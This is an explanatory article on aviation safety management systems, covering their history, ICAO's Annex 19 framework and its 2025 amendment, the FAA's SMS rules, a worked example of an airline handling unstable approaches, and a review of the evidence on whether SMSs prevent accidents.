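# Safety management systems in aviation and ICAO's four pillars

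## Origins and spread of safety management systems, 1972 to 2026

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's systematic way of managing safety. It sets out who is accountable for safety, what the policies are, how people identify and control hazards, and what records they keep. Offshore oil, shipping, railways and aviation all use some version of it. The best-known version comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets civil aviation standards for its 193 member states. It has four components, often called pillars: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

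ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. If water is standing on a short runway, the water is the hazard, and the safety risk is the likelihood and severity of an airliner sliding off the end. A service provider is an organisation that must have an SMS under Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which contains ICAO's safety management standards. Service providers include international airlines, the repair stations that serve them, aircraft and engine makers, air traffic services, airports and many flight schools. Annex 19 concerns only the safe operation of aircraft. A baggage handler's back injury, for example, falls under occupational health law, which is usually handled by a different government department.

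ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of how small an SMS can be. One man runs a workshop that services a single kind of aircraft battery. He keeps reports of incidents in operation, failures on final test and warranty claims, turns each kind of report into an indicator, and acts when an indicator passes the alert level he has set. He also has a simple safety policy, a plan for sending batteries elsewhere if he cannot cope, and a ten-page document describing the system, which his aviation authority has accepted. An airline's SMS has the same parts but much more documentation.

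Before SMS, governments relied mainly on two other approaches. One was to write detailed rules and send inspectors to check that firms obeyed them. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), a study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), uses the nickname "boots, belts and buckles" for this approach, under which a firm had done its duty if it provided the protection listed in the regulations. But rule-writers cannot know every firm's particular hazards. The other approach was to investigate each accident and then change the rules or the machine to prevent a repeat, which could only happen after an accident. An SMS gives the job of looking for hazards to the organisation that runs the operation, on the theory that its people are closest to them.

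The existing rules remained in force as SMS spread. ICAO describes an SMS as an extra layer on top of compliance, so SMS as ICAO wrote it is not deregulation. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018), which gives guidance on carrying out Annex 19, credits aviation's existing safety record to the traditional compliance-based approach.

### From the inspector to the manager

The shift of responsibility began, as far as anyone can date it, in Britain in 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that a firm's own management take responsibility for the workplace safety risks it ran. Robens wanted better systems of safety organisation, more initiative from managers and more participation by employees. Parliament adopted this approach in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which gave employers a general duty to ensure their employees' health and safety as far as reasonably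 practicable. People called this self-regulation. Thomas finds the label problematic, and it is misleading because inspectors remained. To meet such a broad duty, an employer has to know its own risks and be able to show what it has done about them, which takes more than completing a checklist.

After disasters, the idea spread to industries where a single failure can kill many people. In 1976 a small chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of highly toxic dioxins. European lawmakers responded in stages, and the second Seveso directive, of 1996, required safety management systems at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a "safety case" for each installation,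 a written demonstration that it was safe. The safety case would have to show, among other things, that the company's SMS was adequate.

Aviation acquired a theory to support this only later. According to ICAO, safety work concentrated on technical failures until the late 1960s and then on human error. From the mid-1990s it also considered the organisation around the pilot. The best-known idea from this last period is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which represents the defences against an accident as slices of cheese with holes in them. Some holes are active failures, such as a mechanic's missed step. Others are latent conditions, such as a badly designed procedure or a budget decision that did no visible harm for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. If the model is right, disciplining the mechanic repairs only the last slice, and it is managers who can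 repair the earlier ones. ICAO's manual adds Scott Snook's theory of "practical drift", which holds that daily work gradually departs from its intended design because staff find workarounds to get the job done. This drift is a reason to keep checking safe operations as well as unsafe ones.

These are decent arguments for an SMS, and they may well have helped ICAO to adopt the practice, but the practice predates them. The Robens report appeared some twenty years before organisational accidents became a theme in aviation.

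This fits Thomas's assessment for the ATSB. He writes that the regulations imply a strong theoretical foundation, but that SMS "evolved from a haphazard collection" of activities that various industries considered good practice. Firms with a new and open-ended duty wanted to know what would satisfy it, or, as Thomas puts it, "just tell me what I have to do to be compliant". Regulators responded by gathering whatever seemed to work and giving it a name, so a movement away from checklists produced another checklist. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems*, a 2018 report from an intergovernmental think tank, also describes the origins as unclear and organic, but it cites Thomas for the point and so isn't independent support.

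Thomas also points out that the design changed little from one use to the next. Australia's general standards for occupational health and safety systems, published in 2000, mirror the ISO 9000 standards for quality management. Systems for preventing rare catastrophes, such as airliner crashes, have largely the same structure as systems for preventing injuries at work, although nobody had shown in advance that one design would suit both.

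Shipping took up the approach before aviation did. The International Maritime Organization adopted its International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993 and made it mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers from July 1998, and for most other large ships from July 2002. Canada required SMSs on its railways from 2001, and the European Union legislated for railway SMSs in 2004.

### ICAO's standards, 2001 to 2026

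The International Transport Forum puts aviation after rail in this sequence because it dates the change in aviation from Annex 19 in 2013, but ICAO's table of first requirements starts earlier. From 1 November 2001, air traffic services and certified aerodromes had to have a "safety management programme", and from 23 November 2006 they had to have an SMS by that name. The requirement reached airlines and maintenance organisations on 1 January 2009. Training organisations and international general aviation (roughly, private and corporate flying across borders) followed on 18 November 2010, when a common SMS framework also entered the annexes. Aircraft designers and manufacturers came last, on 14 November 2013.

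ICAO also set requirements for governments over the same years. It required states to have a safety programme from November 2006 and what it now calls a state safety programme (SSP) from November 2010. An SSP is a government's own arrangements for managing aviation safety, including its oversight of service providers' SMSs.

By then the provisions were spread across six annexes, each written for a different part of the industry. A conference of the world's aviation directors in March 2006 and a high-level safety conference in spring 2010 recommended a single annex. ICAO's Council, its 36-state governing body, adopted Annex 19 in February 2013. The first edition mostly consolidated existing text. Amendment 1 extended SMS to the makers of engines and propellers and strengthened the legal protection of safety data and of the people who supply them. Amendment 2 revises the framework and extends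 it to international operators of remotely piloted aircraft, the workshops that maintain those aircraft, and certified heliports.

| Text | Adopted | Effective | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 19, first edition | 25 February 2013 | 15 July 2013 | 14 November 2013 |
| Amendment 1 | 2 March 2016 | 11 July 2016 | 7 November 2019 |
| Amendment 2 | 23 June 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 26 November 2026 |

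ICAO has revised its Safety Management Manual (Doc 9859) at roughly the same pace as the annex. The first edition came out in 2006, the second in 2009, the third in May 2013 and the fourth in 2018. The date for the second comes from GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, because the fourth edition's title page omits that edition. ICAO planned a fifth edition for the last quarter of 2025, but its safety management page still described the fourth in November 2026.

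### How an ICAO standard binds a state

ICAO's standards bind states rather than airlines, and each state must then bind its own service providers through national law. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter that sent the new text to governments, describes the procedure. After the Council adopts an amendment, states have a few months to register disapproval, and the text fails only if a majority do so. Amendments pass easily under this rule because states that don't respond are counted as not objecting. Many states don't respond to ICAO's consultations either, and 83 replied when it asked governments about the draft of Amendment 2.

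A standard in force has what ICAO calls "conditional binding force", which means it binds a state unless that state has notified ICAO of a difference. Article 38 of the Convention requires a state to give this notice whenever its rules or practices depart from the standard. In the notice, the state identifies the paragraph, describes how national practice departs from it, gives the reason, and tells ICAO whether and when it intends to comply. ICAO sorts differences into three categories: the national rule is stricter, it achieves the same end by another method, or it is weaker or missing. Other governments can then see how the state's rules compare with the standard. Voting against an amendment does not count as filing a difference, so a state that disapproved of Amendment 2 and was outvoted still had to file separately by 26 October 2026.

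All this applies to standards, which use the word "shall". Annex 19 also contains recommended practices, which use "should", and ICAO only invites states to report differences from these.

A state can lawfully stay outside a standard if it gives notice that it does. How well this works depends on how candid and prompt states are, and ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly found the timeliness of the notices "not entirely satisfactory". ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999, but it was slow to start checking safety management. It published its audit questions on the subject in November 2014, and ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 1 to Annex 19* (2016) postponed their use in monitoring until January 2018.

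### The American rule

ICAO's date for airlines was 1 January 2009, but national rules can come years later, as in the United States. Australia required its regular public transport operators to have an SMS from 2009, after most of a decade of guidance and training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its rule, Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 2015, and airlines had to have their systems in place from 2018, according to Reuters' *US FAA to mandate use of safety tool by charter airlines, manufacturers* (2024).

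That rule covered only the big carriers. The push to extend it came partly from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, and partly from the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The FAA later drew on recommendations from an international panel of regulators that had reviewed the aircraft's flight control system. In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to require an SMS of companies that hold both the design approval and the production approval for an aircraft, though Boeing already had one voluntarily.

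The FAA proposed the extension in January 2023 and published the final rule, FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), on 26 April 2024. The rule was prompted in part by Boeing and covers manufacturers, but almost all the businesses it affects are small commuter, charter and commercial air tour operators. NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators* reports the FAA's count of about 1,848 commuter and charter operators, 694 air tour operators and 65 holders of design or production certificates.

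The FAA softened several parts of the rule after public comment. It gave existing charter and air tour operators 36 months instead of 24 and excused certain single-pilot operators from some requirements. It also clarified that the rule does not cover companies that only produce parts, and it excluded foreign manufacturers whose designs it has only validated. Finally, it dropped a plan to adopt ICAO's wording on hazards. ICAO's definition includes anything with the "potential to" cause an accident, while the FAA's is limited to what "could foreseeably" cause one and so excludes unforeseeable hazards.

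Charter operators must file a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027. The FAA does not require its own acceptance of their safety management systems (SMS), which makes the declaration especially important. It is hard to tell how many operators will be ready. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) reported that, in August 2026, most had not yet said that they would meet the mandate. Some of them may be partway through the work, since NATA's *Member Update* explained that an operator files the declaration only after it has developed and implemented its SMS. Still, the lack of declarations is not reassuring with nine months left. The requirement also seems to be spreading through the manufacturing supply chain. AirPro News' *GE Aerospace Helps Suppliers Adopt Safety Management Systems* (2026) reported in September that GE Aerospace was helping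 suppliers, including Woodward, build their own systems.

The FAA lists the European Union, Brazil, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Australia among the other authorities that had introduced SMS requirements by 2024 or were introducing them. Fewer authorities had extended the requirements to design and manufacturing, partly because fewer countries build aircraft. The European Union, Japan and New Zealand had done so.

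### Health care

Hospitals borrowed the idea from these industries. In the Netherlands, Rein Willems, then head of Shell's Dutch company, advised the health minister in 2004 that hospitals should adopt safety management systems. Hospital and professional associations then ran a national programme from 2008 to 2012. It aimed for every Dutch hospital to have an SMS by the end of the programme, and it gave hospitals ten clinical themes to work on, including wound infections after surgery and high-risk medication.

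England took up the subject later and more tentatively. In 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients much as the ATSB investigates transport accidents, published *Safety management systems: an introduction for healthcare*. It described how other industries organise an SMS and considered what the National Health Service could learn from them, but it did not set hospitals a deadline as the Dutch programme had.

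## The ICAO framework in force since November 2026

The framework is Appendix 2 to Annex 19 and is a few pages long. It has four components and twelve elements. ICAO treats all twelve elements as a minimum, so a battery workshop needs them as much as an airline does. Most of the practical detail is in the Safety Management Manual, which is not binding. ICAO usually states each duty without giving the reason for it, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

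| Element | What the organisation must do | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Safety policy, objectives and resources** | | |
| 1.1 Management commitment | Issue a signed policy that promises resources and states when discipline will not apply; set safety objectives | Managers praise safety and reward only punctuality |
| 1.2 Safety accountability and responsibilities | Name an accountable executive; define who may accept which risks | Everyone assumes that someone else has decided |
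| 1.3 Appointment of key safety personnel | Appoint a safety manager without conflicts of interest | Nobody has the time or independence to run the system |
| 1.4 Coordination of emergency response planning | Fit any emergency plan it must have to its partners' plans | Airline and airport find out after a crash that their plans clash |
| 1.5 SMS documentation | Keep an SMS manual and operating records | Knowledge leaves with the people who had it |
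| **2. Safety risk management** | | |
| 2.1 Hazard identification | Look for hazards both before and after something goes wrong | An accident is the first sign of a hazard |
| 2.2 Safety risk assessment and mitigation | Analyse, assess and control the risks | Effort goes to the most recent scare |
| **3. Safety assurance** | | |
| 3.1 Safety performance measurement and monitoring | Measure performance and check that controls work | A control fails and nobody notices |
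| 3.2 The management of change | Identify changes that may affect risk and manage the risks they bring | A commercial decision undoes an old safeguard |
| 3.3 Continual improvement of the SMS | Assess the SMS's own processes | The system decays into paperwork |
| **4. Safety promotion** | | |
| 4.1 Training and education | Train people for their own part in the SMS | Staff don't know what to report, or how |
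| 4.2 Safety communication | Pass on critical information and explain new procedures | Crews ignore a rule because they never heard the reason |

An invented airline shows how the parts of the framework work together. It flies to an airport where, for years, about 12 in every 1,000 landings followed an unstable approach. In an unstable approach, the aircraft is too high, too fast or not properly set up when near the ground. In spring the airline moves several arrivals into the early evening, and the rate rises to 30 per 1,000.

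### Who may accept a risk

Each service provider has to name one accountable executive, who answers for the SMS whatever other jobs they hold. ICAO's manual describes this person as typically the chief executive, with control of money and staff and the authority to stop an operation. Rank matters because the remedy for the unstable approaches in the example may be to move flights back to less profitable times, which a chief executive can order but a safety director could only request.

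In ICAO's terms, people may delegate responsibilities but not accountabilities. The manual is less clear about who may make risk decisions. ICAO writes in one paragraph that the accountable executive cannot delegate decisions about safety risks, but four paragraphs later it allows a lower-level manager to decide whether a risk is tolerable, up to a certain level. The two passages are consistent only if the executive sets the limits and managers decide within them. This is also the natural reading of the annex, which requires the organisation to define which levels of management may make these decisions. A risk above a manager's limit goes to someone more senior.

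The safety manager runs the system and reports to the accountable executive, but sits on the top safety committee only as an adviser. ICAO warns against giving the job to someone like the finance manager, who would compete with the safety department for the same money.

At the invented airline, nobody may accept an intolerable risk. The head of flight operations may accept a tolerable risk unless the worst outcome is a fatal crash, in which case the chief executive has to sign.

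### Finding the hazard

The safety office first learns of the problem from a first officer's voluntary report. Controllers had kept the aircraft high until late, so the crew had to descend steeply, and they landed even though they were still too fast at 1,000 feet. The safety office then checks the recorded flight data and finds the jump from 12 to 30. ICAO classes both sources as proactive because they pick up events that hurt nobody. The reactive method is to investigate incidents and accidents, and the annex requires a combination of proactive and reactive methods.

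The airline has enough landings to take the rise seriously. At 500 a month, the old rate gives an average of 6 unstable approaches and the new one gives 15. If such events happened independently at the old rate, a month with 15 or more would occur by chance about once in 700 months. With only 100 landings a month, the same rates would give averages of 1.2 and 3, and 3 or more would occur by chance in about one month out of eight.

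ICAO's manual warns that people often confuse hazards with their consequences. At the invented airline, the hazard is the late, steep descent, and the possible consequence is an aircraft running off the end of the runway. An airline that recorded "unstable approaches" as the hazard would probably send its pilots a warning memo, and the controllers would carry on as before.

The descent results from both the airline's timetable and the way controllers handle evening traffic. The amended annex now explicitly covers hazards at such "internal and external interfaces", and the manual already advised organisations to work together to identify them where possible.

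No organisation can list every conceivable hazard. In the manual, ICAO asks for due diligence in identifying significant and reasonably foreseeable hazards. In practice, its position is therefore closer to the FAA's "could foreseeably" wording than the two definitions suggest.

### Rating the risk

The manual offers an example matrix with five levels of probability and five of severity. ICAO sorts the 25 combinations into three groups.

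| Probability | A Catastrophic | B Hazardous | C Major | D Minor | E Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4 Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
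| 1 Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The airline has to rate the probability of the overrun, not of the unstable approach, which is frequent at 30 per 1,000. It judges an overrun "remote", which ICAO explains as unlikely but possible. Following the manual, it rates severity by the worst foreseeable outcome, here a destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths, which is catastrophic. The resulting risk is 3A, which is intolerable, so the airline must act immediately or stop the flights.

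The same day, the head of flight operations tells crews to refuse any descent they cannot fly within limits and to carry extra fuel on evening arrivals, so that concern about fuel does not discourage a second approach. Over the next few weeks, the air traffic service agrees to start descents earlier, and the airline moves two flights out of the busiest half-hour. The airline also checks for side effects, as the manual advises, since crews who abandon more approaches add to the evening traffic.

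The safety team then rates the risk again. An overrun would be as bad as before, so the severity stays at A, but the team now judges the probability "improbable". That gives 2A, which is tolerable, and the chief executive signs for it. ICAO notes that likelihood is generally easier to reduce than severity.

### The trouble with matrices

The main objection to risk matrices is that coarse categories can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the airline draws the line between remote and improbable at one event in 10 million flights. One hazard would kill two people once in 8 million flights, and another would kill 150 people once in 12 million. Both are catastrophic, because ICAO's example table has a single category for "multiple deaths". The first hazard rates 3A and requires immediate action. The second rates 2A, and management may accept it. But the expected deaths per million flights are

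$$\frac{2}{8} = 0.25 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{150}{12} = 12.5,$$

so the matrix gives priority to a risk fifty times smaller.

A matrix also rates hazards one at a time. If a safety team splits one hazard into five narrower ones, each may drop a row although the flying is no safer. A rating of 3A is a label, and the example tables don't show how much worse it is than 2A, even though ICAO's manual says a matrix expresses risk "in a quantitative format" and allows "direct magnitude comparison".

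The ICAO annex requires a process that ensures the analysis, assessment and control of risks, but it does not require a matrix or any other particular method. The manual presents its tables as examples and suggests numerical definitions where the data are good enough. It also allows more sophisticated methods, and advises the operator and its aviation authority to agree on the one used. Operators adapt the tables. For example, a matrix from Incheon airport in South Korea, published on ICAO's implementation website, rates severity by casualties, the dollar cost of damage, and operational losses such as a closure.

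This is a fair defence of the standard but a weaker one of everyday practice. Incheon's version is still a matrix, and finer categories reduce the misranking without removing it. Multiplying frequency by harm would avoid the problem in principle, but estimates of how often very rare accidents happen are often little better than guesses. The matrix seems good enough for deciding who has to sign for a risk but poor for ranking a long list of risks.

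### Testing the controls

The 2A rating is a forecast, which the airline checks through safety assurance. The airline's safety performance indicator is the number of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings at this airport. The airline sets a target of 12 and a trigger level of 20, at which it must act. The rate is 22 in the first month, so the safety team looks again and finds that the weekend controllers did not know about the agreement on earlier descents. After the air traffic service briefs them, the rate falls to 14 by the third month.

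In this way the second and third components inform each other. Risk management produces controls and a prediction of how much they will help. Monitoring tests that prediction, and any failed control or new hazard it finds goes back to risk management for assessment. Without monitoring, the 2A rating would have stayed in the hazard register all summer while crews kept making steep descents every weekend.

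Overruns are far too rare to count at one airport, so the airline's indicator is the rate of a more common event that can lead to them. A rate of 14 is good evidence that the descents have improved, but much weaker evidence that the likelihood of an overrun has fallen from remote to improbable.

ICAO also wants internal audits to check whether staff follow a procedure and, separately, whether the procedure achieves its purpose. In its manual, ICAO prefers auditors who are independent of the work they check and suggests outside auditors for firms that cannot arrange this internally.

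Nobody saw the problem coming because the airline's process for managing change covered only new aircraft, routes and procedures, and the commercial department thought of the timetable as its own business. ICAO's requirement is wider. The organisation must identify any change that may affect the level of safety risk and, by the manual's definition, do so before the change takes effect. Such a change is hard to recognise when it doesn't look like a safety matter. Copenhagen Airport, whose template is on ICAO's website, therefore assesses the risk of every change, which is thorough and presumably expensive. The invented airline chooses a cheaper method, in which planners answer a page of questions about each timetable change, and a full assessment follows if arrivals move into different traffic or light conditions. Repairing its own process in this way is what ICAO means by continual improvement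 of the SMS.

### Telling the crews

Under the annex, communication for safety promotion must explain why the organisation takes particular safety actions and why it introduces or changes procedures. In its message, the airline tells crews that unstable approaches at the airport more than doubled after the schedule change and that late descents were the main cause. It also sets out what the controllers have agreed to do, and repeats that crews may refuse a descent and will have the fuel for a second approach. An order to abandon more approaches, without this explanation, would have sounded like blame. The airline replies separately to the first officer who wrote the report, because the manual recommends feedback to everyone who files one, partly to encourage further reports.

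In training, pilots on the route practise the steep descent in a simulator, and the timetable planners learn how to use their new page of questions.

### The state's side

A government's state safety programme has the same four components as a company's SMS. It depends on ordinary regulation, including an aviation law, an authority with enough money and qualified staff, licensing, inspections and a way to make companies fix the problems inspectors find. ICAO adds that the annex does not transfer any of a company's responsibilities to the state.

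Each SMS must be acceptable to a particular state. For an airline, this is the state where it has its principal place of business. For an aircraft maker, it is the states with jurisdiction over the design organisation and over final assembly, which may be different countries. International operators of large or turbojet private aeroplanes must instead meet criteria set by the state where the aircraft is registered. ICAO's phrase "made acceptable to" leaves some room for interpretation. American charter operators declare compliance without formal acceptance by the FAA, which does not clearly satisfy ICAO's wording when those operators fly abroad.

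After accepting a service provider's SMS, States must now assess it periodically, monitor the provider's safety performance and direct their inspections towards the areas of greatest concern. Previously ICAO only recommended that States review an individual provider's performance from time to time.

A state must also have a policy on which safety events a company with an SMS may resolve internally. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to a regional safety meeting in Cairo, lists this as a recommendation that has become a standard. ICAO also renamed it from an "enforcement" to a "surveillance" policy. In the first officer's report, for example, the crew broke a company rule by landing too fast. Airlines would soon stop disclosing such lapses if the authority prosecuted every one, but they would be judging themselves if it left everything to them. ICAO requires that the authority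 be satisfied with the outcome, but each state decides which events qualify for internal resolution.

### What a safety report may be used for

Reports like the first officer's have legal protection too. States must not disclose safety data from voluntary reporting systems to the public, use them in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations, or use them for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety. ICAO recommends but does not require extending this protection to mandatory reports. States with freedom-of-information laws must exempt voluntarily supplied data from disclosure.

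A competent authority, which may be a court, can lift the protection on any of three grounds:

- The facts reasonably indicate that the event may have resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime, as national law defines them.
- The proper administration of justice requires release, and the benefits outweigh the likely damage to future reporting.
- Safety itself requires release, and the benefits again outweigh that damage.

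Only the second and third grounds involve weighing the effect on future reporting. The first depends on national law, so a pilot who makes the same mistake in two countries may have quite different protection in each. Data that the authority releases may go to court under safeguards such as closed proceedings, and anything made public must either comply with privacy laws or be anonymous or summarized. The protection never prevents a state from acting on a report to improve safety, so an authority that learns of a cracked part from a confidential report can still ground the aircraft.

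These provisions are addressed to states. National law and an employer's safety policy largely determine what the employer may do to its own staff. The policy must describe unacceptable behaviour and the circumstances in which discipline would not apply. The manual recommends that only a few people, typically the safety manager and the investigators, know who wrote a report.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

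Some changes are slight. The first component was renamed from "safety policy and objectives" to "safety policy, objectives and resources", but the 2018 manual already made resources part of the accountable executive's job. The explicit mention of interfaces is more useful. Each SMS now needs a description of the organisation's system that identifies its relevant interfaces, in addition to the duty to look for hazards at those interfaces.

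The amendment extends the SMS requirement to certified heliports and to drone operators authorised to fly internationally, so it doesn't apply to a company that only delivers parcels by drone within one country. ICAO also recommends that states periodically consider requiring an SMS in other parts of aviation, such as ground handling.

The largest change in principle is that states no longer have to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for their whole civil aviation system, expressed in indicators and targets. Many states found this difficult, and after a review ICAO replaced it with a duty to set indicators, with qualitative measures as needed and targets "where appropriate". The annex still defines safety as a state in which risks are controlled "to an acceptable level". The new requirement is weaker, though perhaps sensibly so if states produced the old numbers mostly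 to satisfy auditors.

Implementation will probably lag behind the amendment for some time. ICAO estimated that states and companies would need two to five years to adopt the new provisions on measuring performance, but the amendment became applicable seventeen months after its adoption. The fifth edition of the manual does not seem to have been published yet, and the fourth still uses the old definition of the acceptable level of safety performance. ICAO has, however, published the companion *Safety Intelligence Manual*, on collecting, analysing and sharing safety data.

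## Evidence that safety management systems prevent accidents

ICAO requires organisations to check that their safety controls work. Checking whether SMSs themselves work is much harder, mainly because airline accidents are rare. Suppose that airlines without an SMS have one accident per million flights and that an SMS halves the rate. A researcher compares two groups of airlines that fly equally often, one with SMSs and one without. How many flights does each group need before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance?

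Accident counts vary by chance, and large counts vary more than small ones. Square roots are easier to compare, because the square root of a count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever the average. The difference between two such square roots has a variance of about 1/2. If the group without SMSs expects *A* accidents and the other expects half as many, the gap between the square roots is √*A* (1 − √0.5). A conventional study uses a two-sided 5% test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. This gives

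$$A = \frac{2.80^2}{2\,(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2} \approx 46.$$

At one accident per million flights, each group therefore needs about 46 million flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025. Fatal accidents are rarer, at one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

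| Accidents counted | Reduction to detect | Flights needed in each group | Years of world traffic at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 1 per million | One half | 46 million | 1.2 |
| All, at 1 per million | One fifth | 352 million | 9.1 |
| Fatal, at 1 per 5.6 million | One half | 256 million | 6.6 |
| Fatal, at 1 per 5.6 million | One fifth | 2.0 billion | 51 |

Even these numbers measure the effect of SMSs only if the two groups are otherwise alike, which is unlikely. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Fly Safe and Choose an Airline Smartly* (2025) reports that a study of hundreds of airlines linked accidents to finances and corporate governance. A rich, well-run airline will probably have both a better SMS and fewer crashes, whether or not the SMS prevents crashes. The United States also no longer has a comparison group, since every large airline there now has an SMS.

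The worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, while SMS requirements were spreading. But the improvement began earlier, so this trend can't show whether SMS prevents accidents either. In its airline rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the FAA noted that the US airline accident rate had already fallen substantially over the previous ten years.

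### Three reviews of the research

Most studies of SMS effectiveness concern events more common than air crashes. For his 2012 review, Thomas searched seven databases and retrieved 2,009 articles. He kept 37 English-language, peer-reviewed articles that gave quantitative evidence on the effectiveness of an SMS or its parts. Of these, 23 concerned injuries at work and 14 concerned low-probability, high-consequence accidents such as airliner crashes. (One of his tables gives the latter total as 17, but its rows add up to 14.) Three of the 37 came from aviation, two from shipping and none from railways.

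Eighteen of the studies relied on people's own reports of how safe they or their firms were. Thomas distrusts these because the same person often rates both the SMS and its results, so an optimistic manager can produce a correlation even if the SMS has no effect. The other 19 used objective measures such as injury rates or observed behaviour. The review's only randomised trial, at 15 American manufacturing sites, tested a programme that got workers more involved in health and safety, but the researchers reported no safety outcomes.

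Fifteen of the 19 objective studies dealt with workplace safety, and most had positive results. In Italian manufacturing, for example, firms with an SMS averaged 7.03 accidents a year, compared with 15.05 for firms without one. However, firms that adopt an SMS may be more careful to begin with.

Only four of the 19 studies dealt with rare catastrophes, and Thomas discusses three of them. At hazardous sites in Europe, scores on a standard audit of safety management did not predict either lost-time injuries or leaks. In British offshore oil and gas, management commitment and health programmes were associated with lower accident rates. American researchers studying several industries found only weak evidence that a good record on everyday injuries predicts a good record on catastrophes.

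In his summary, Thomas writes that SMSs "appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries". But in the body of the review he reports "no consistent findings" on rare catastrophes and concludes that even the most recent research cannot adequately show whether SMSs work. Most likely, he generalized in the summary from the good results on workplace injuries to high-risk industries as a whole. The American result is a direct reason not to generalize in this way.

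Thomas's review included no rail studies, and none of its three aviation studies compared accident rates. One examined maintenance errors, another used a survey to work out which parts of an SMS influence the others, and the third measured employees' attitudes to unsafe acts. Yet *The implementation of Safety Management Systems in healthcare* (Zhelev, de Bell and colleagues, 2025) cites Thomas as having concluded that SMSs improved safety in aviation, shipping and rail, for instance by reducing accident rates.

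Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) were more cautious in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, an older review from Canada's Institute for Work and Health. They found 13 studies of adequate quality and rated one of them as high quality. The results were generally positive, with a few null findings and no negative ones, but the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against these systems because the studies were few, mostly weak and hard to compare or generalise from. Disappointing results are also less likely to be published, which may partly explain the lack of negative findings. Thomas includes this review among his 37 articles, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

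Any effect of an SMS should be easier to detect in health care, because hospitals harm patients far more often than airlines crash. Zhelev and colleagues reviewed 53 publications from five countries. Of these, 24 were about the Netherlands, the only one of the five with a national programme explicitly modelled on an SMS. In the first Dutch results, the share of admissions with potentially preventable harm fell from 2.9% to 1.6% between 2008 and 2011–12, a drop of 45%. Potentially avoidable deaths fell from 5.5% to 2.6% of all hospital deaths over the same period.

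Much of this improvement disappeared when researchers corrected for changes in the mix of patients and for the clustering of the data. The corrected fall in preventable harm was 30%, from 2.0% to 1.4%, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10), possibly because the sample was too small. Later measurements, in 2015–16 and 2019, showed no further decline.

Zhelev and colleagues nevertheless think there is enough evidence that the programme contributed to some improvements, directly or by starting a wider movement for patient safety. That seems plausible, but the hospitals were also working on ten clinical themes, and the reviewers found it difficult to say how much the SMS itself mattered. For example, following better rules for treating sepsis may save lives under any management system.

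### How the FAA estimated the benefits

The FAA had to weigh costs and benefits before issuing its rules, whether or not good studies existed. For the 2015 airline rule, its staff reviewed past accidents and judged which ones an SMS might have mitigated. They counted 123 airline accidents in fiscal years 2001 to 2010, down from 172 before they revised the figure in response to public comments. The size of the revision suggests that the count depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the accident reports.

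The agency estimated the rule's benefits at $205.0 million to $472.3 million over ten years and its costs at $224.3 million, so at the low end the costs exceed the benefits. The cost estimate also excludes what airlines would spend fixing the hazards they found, although the benefits depend on those fixes.

Still, the rule wouldn't have to prevent many deaths to justify its cost. The FAA valued a life at $8.9 million, so preventing 26 deaths in a decade would cover the estimated cost of $224.3 million. Preventing one crash of a regional jet with 64 people on board would cover it more than twice. An effect of that size would be too small to detect in the accident statistics.

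When the agency extended the requirement in 2024, it estimated costs of $47.4 million a year but put no figure on the benefits. It again counted accidents that an SMS might have mitigated. Among accidents with deaths or serious injuries from 2015 to 2019, these included 35 of the 215 involving commuter and charter operators and 4 of the 33 involving air tour operators. The agency also found 11 accidents that better safety management by designers and manufacturers might have mitigated. It said the probability that an SMS would have mitigated these accidents was uncertain.

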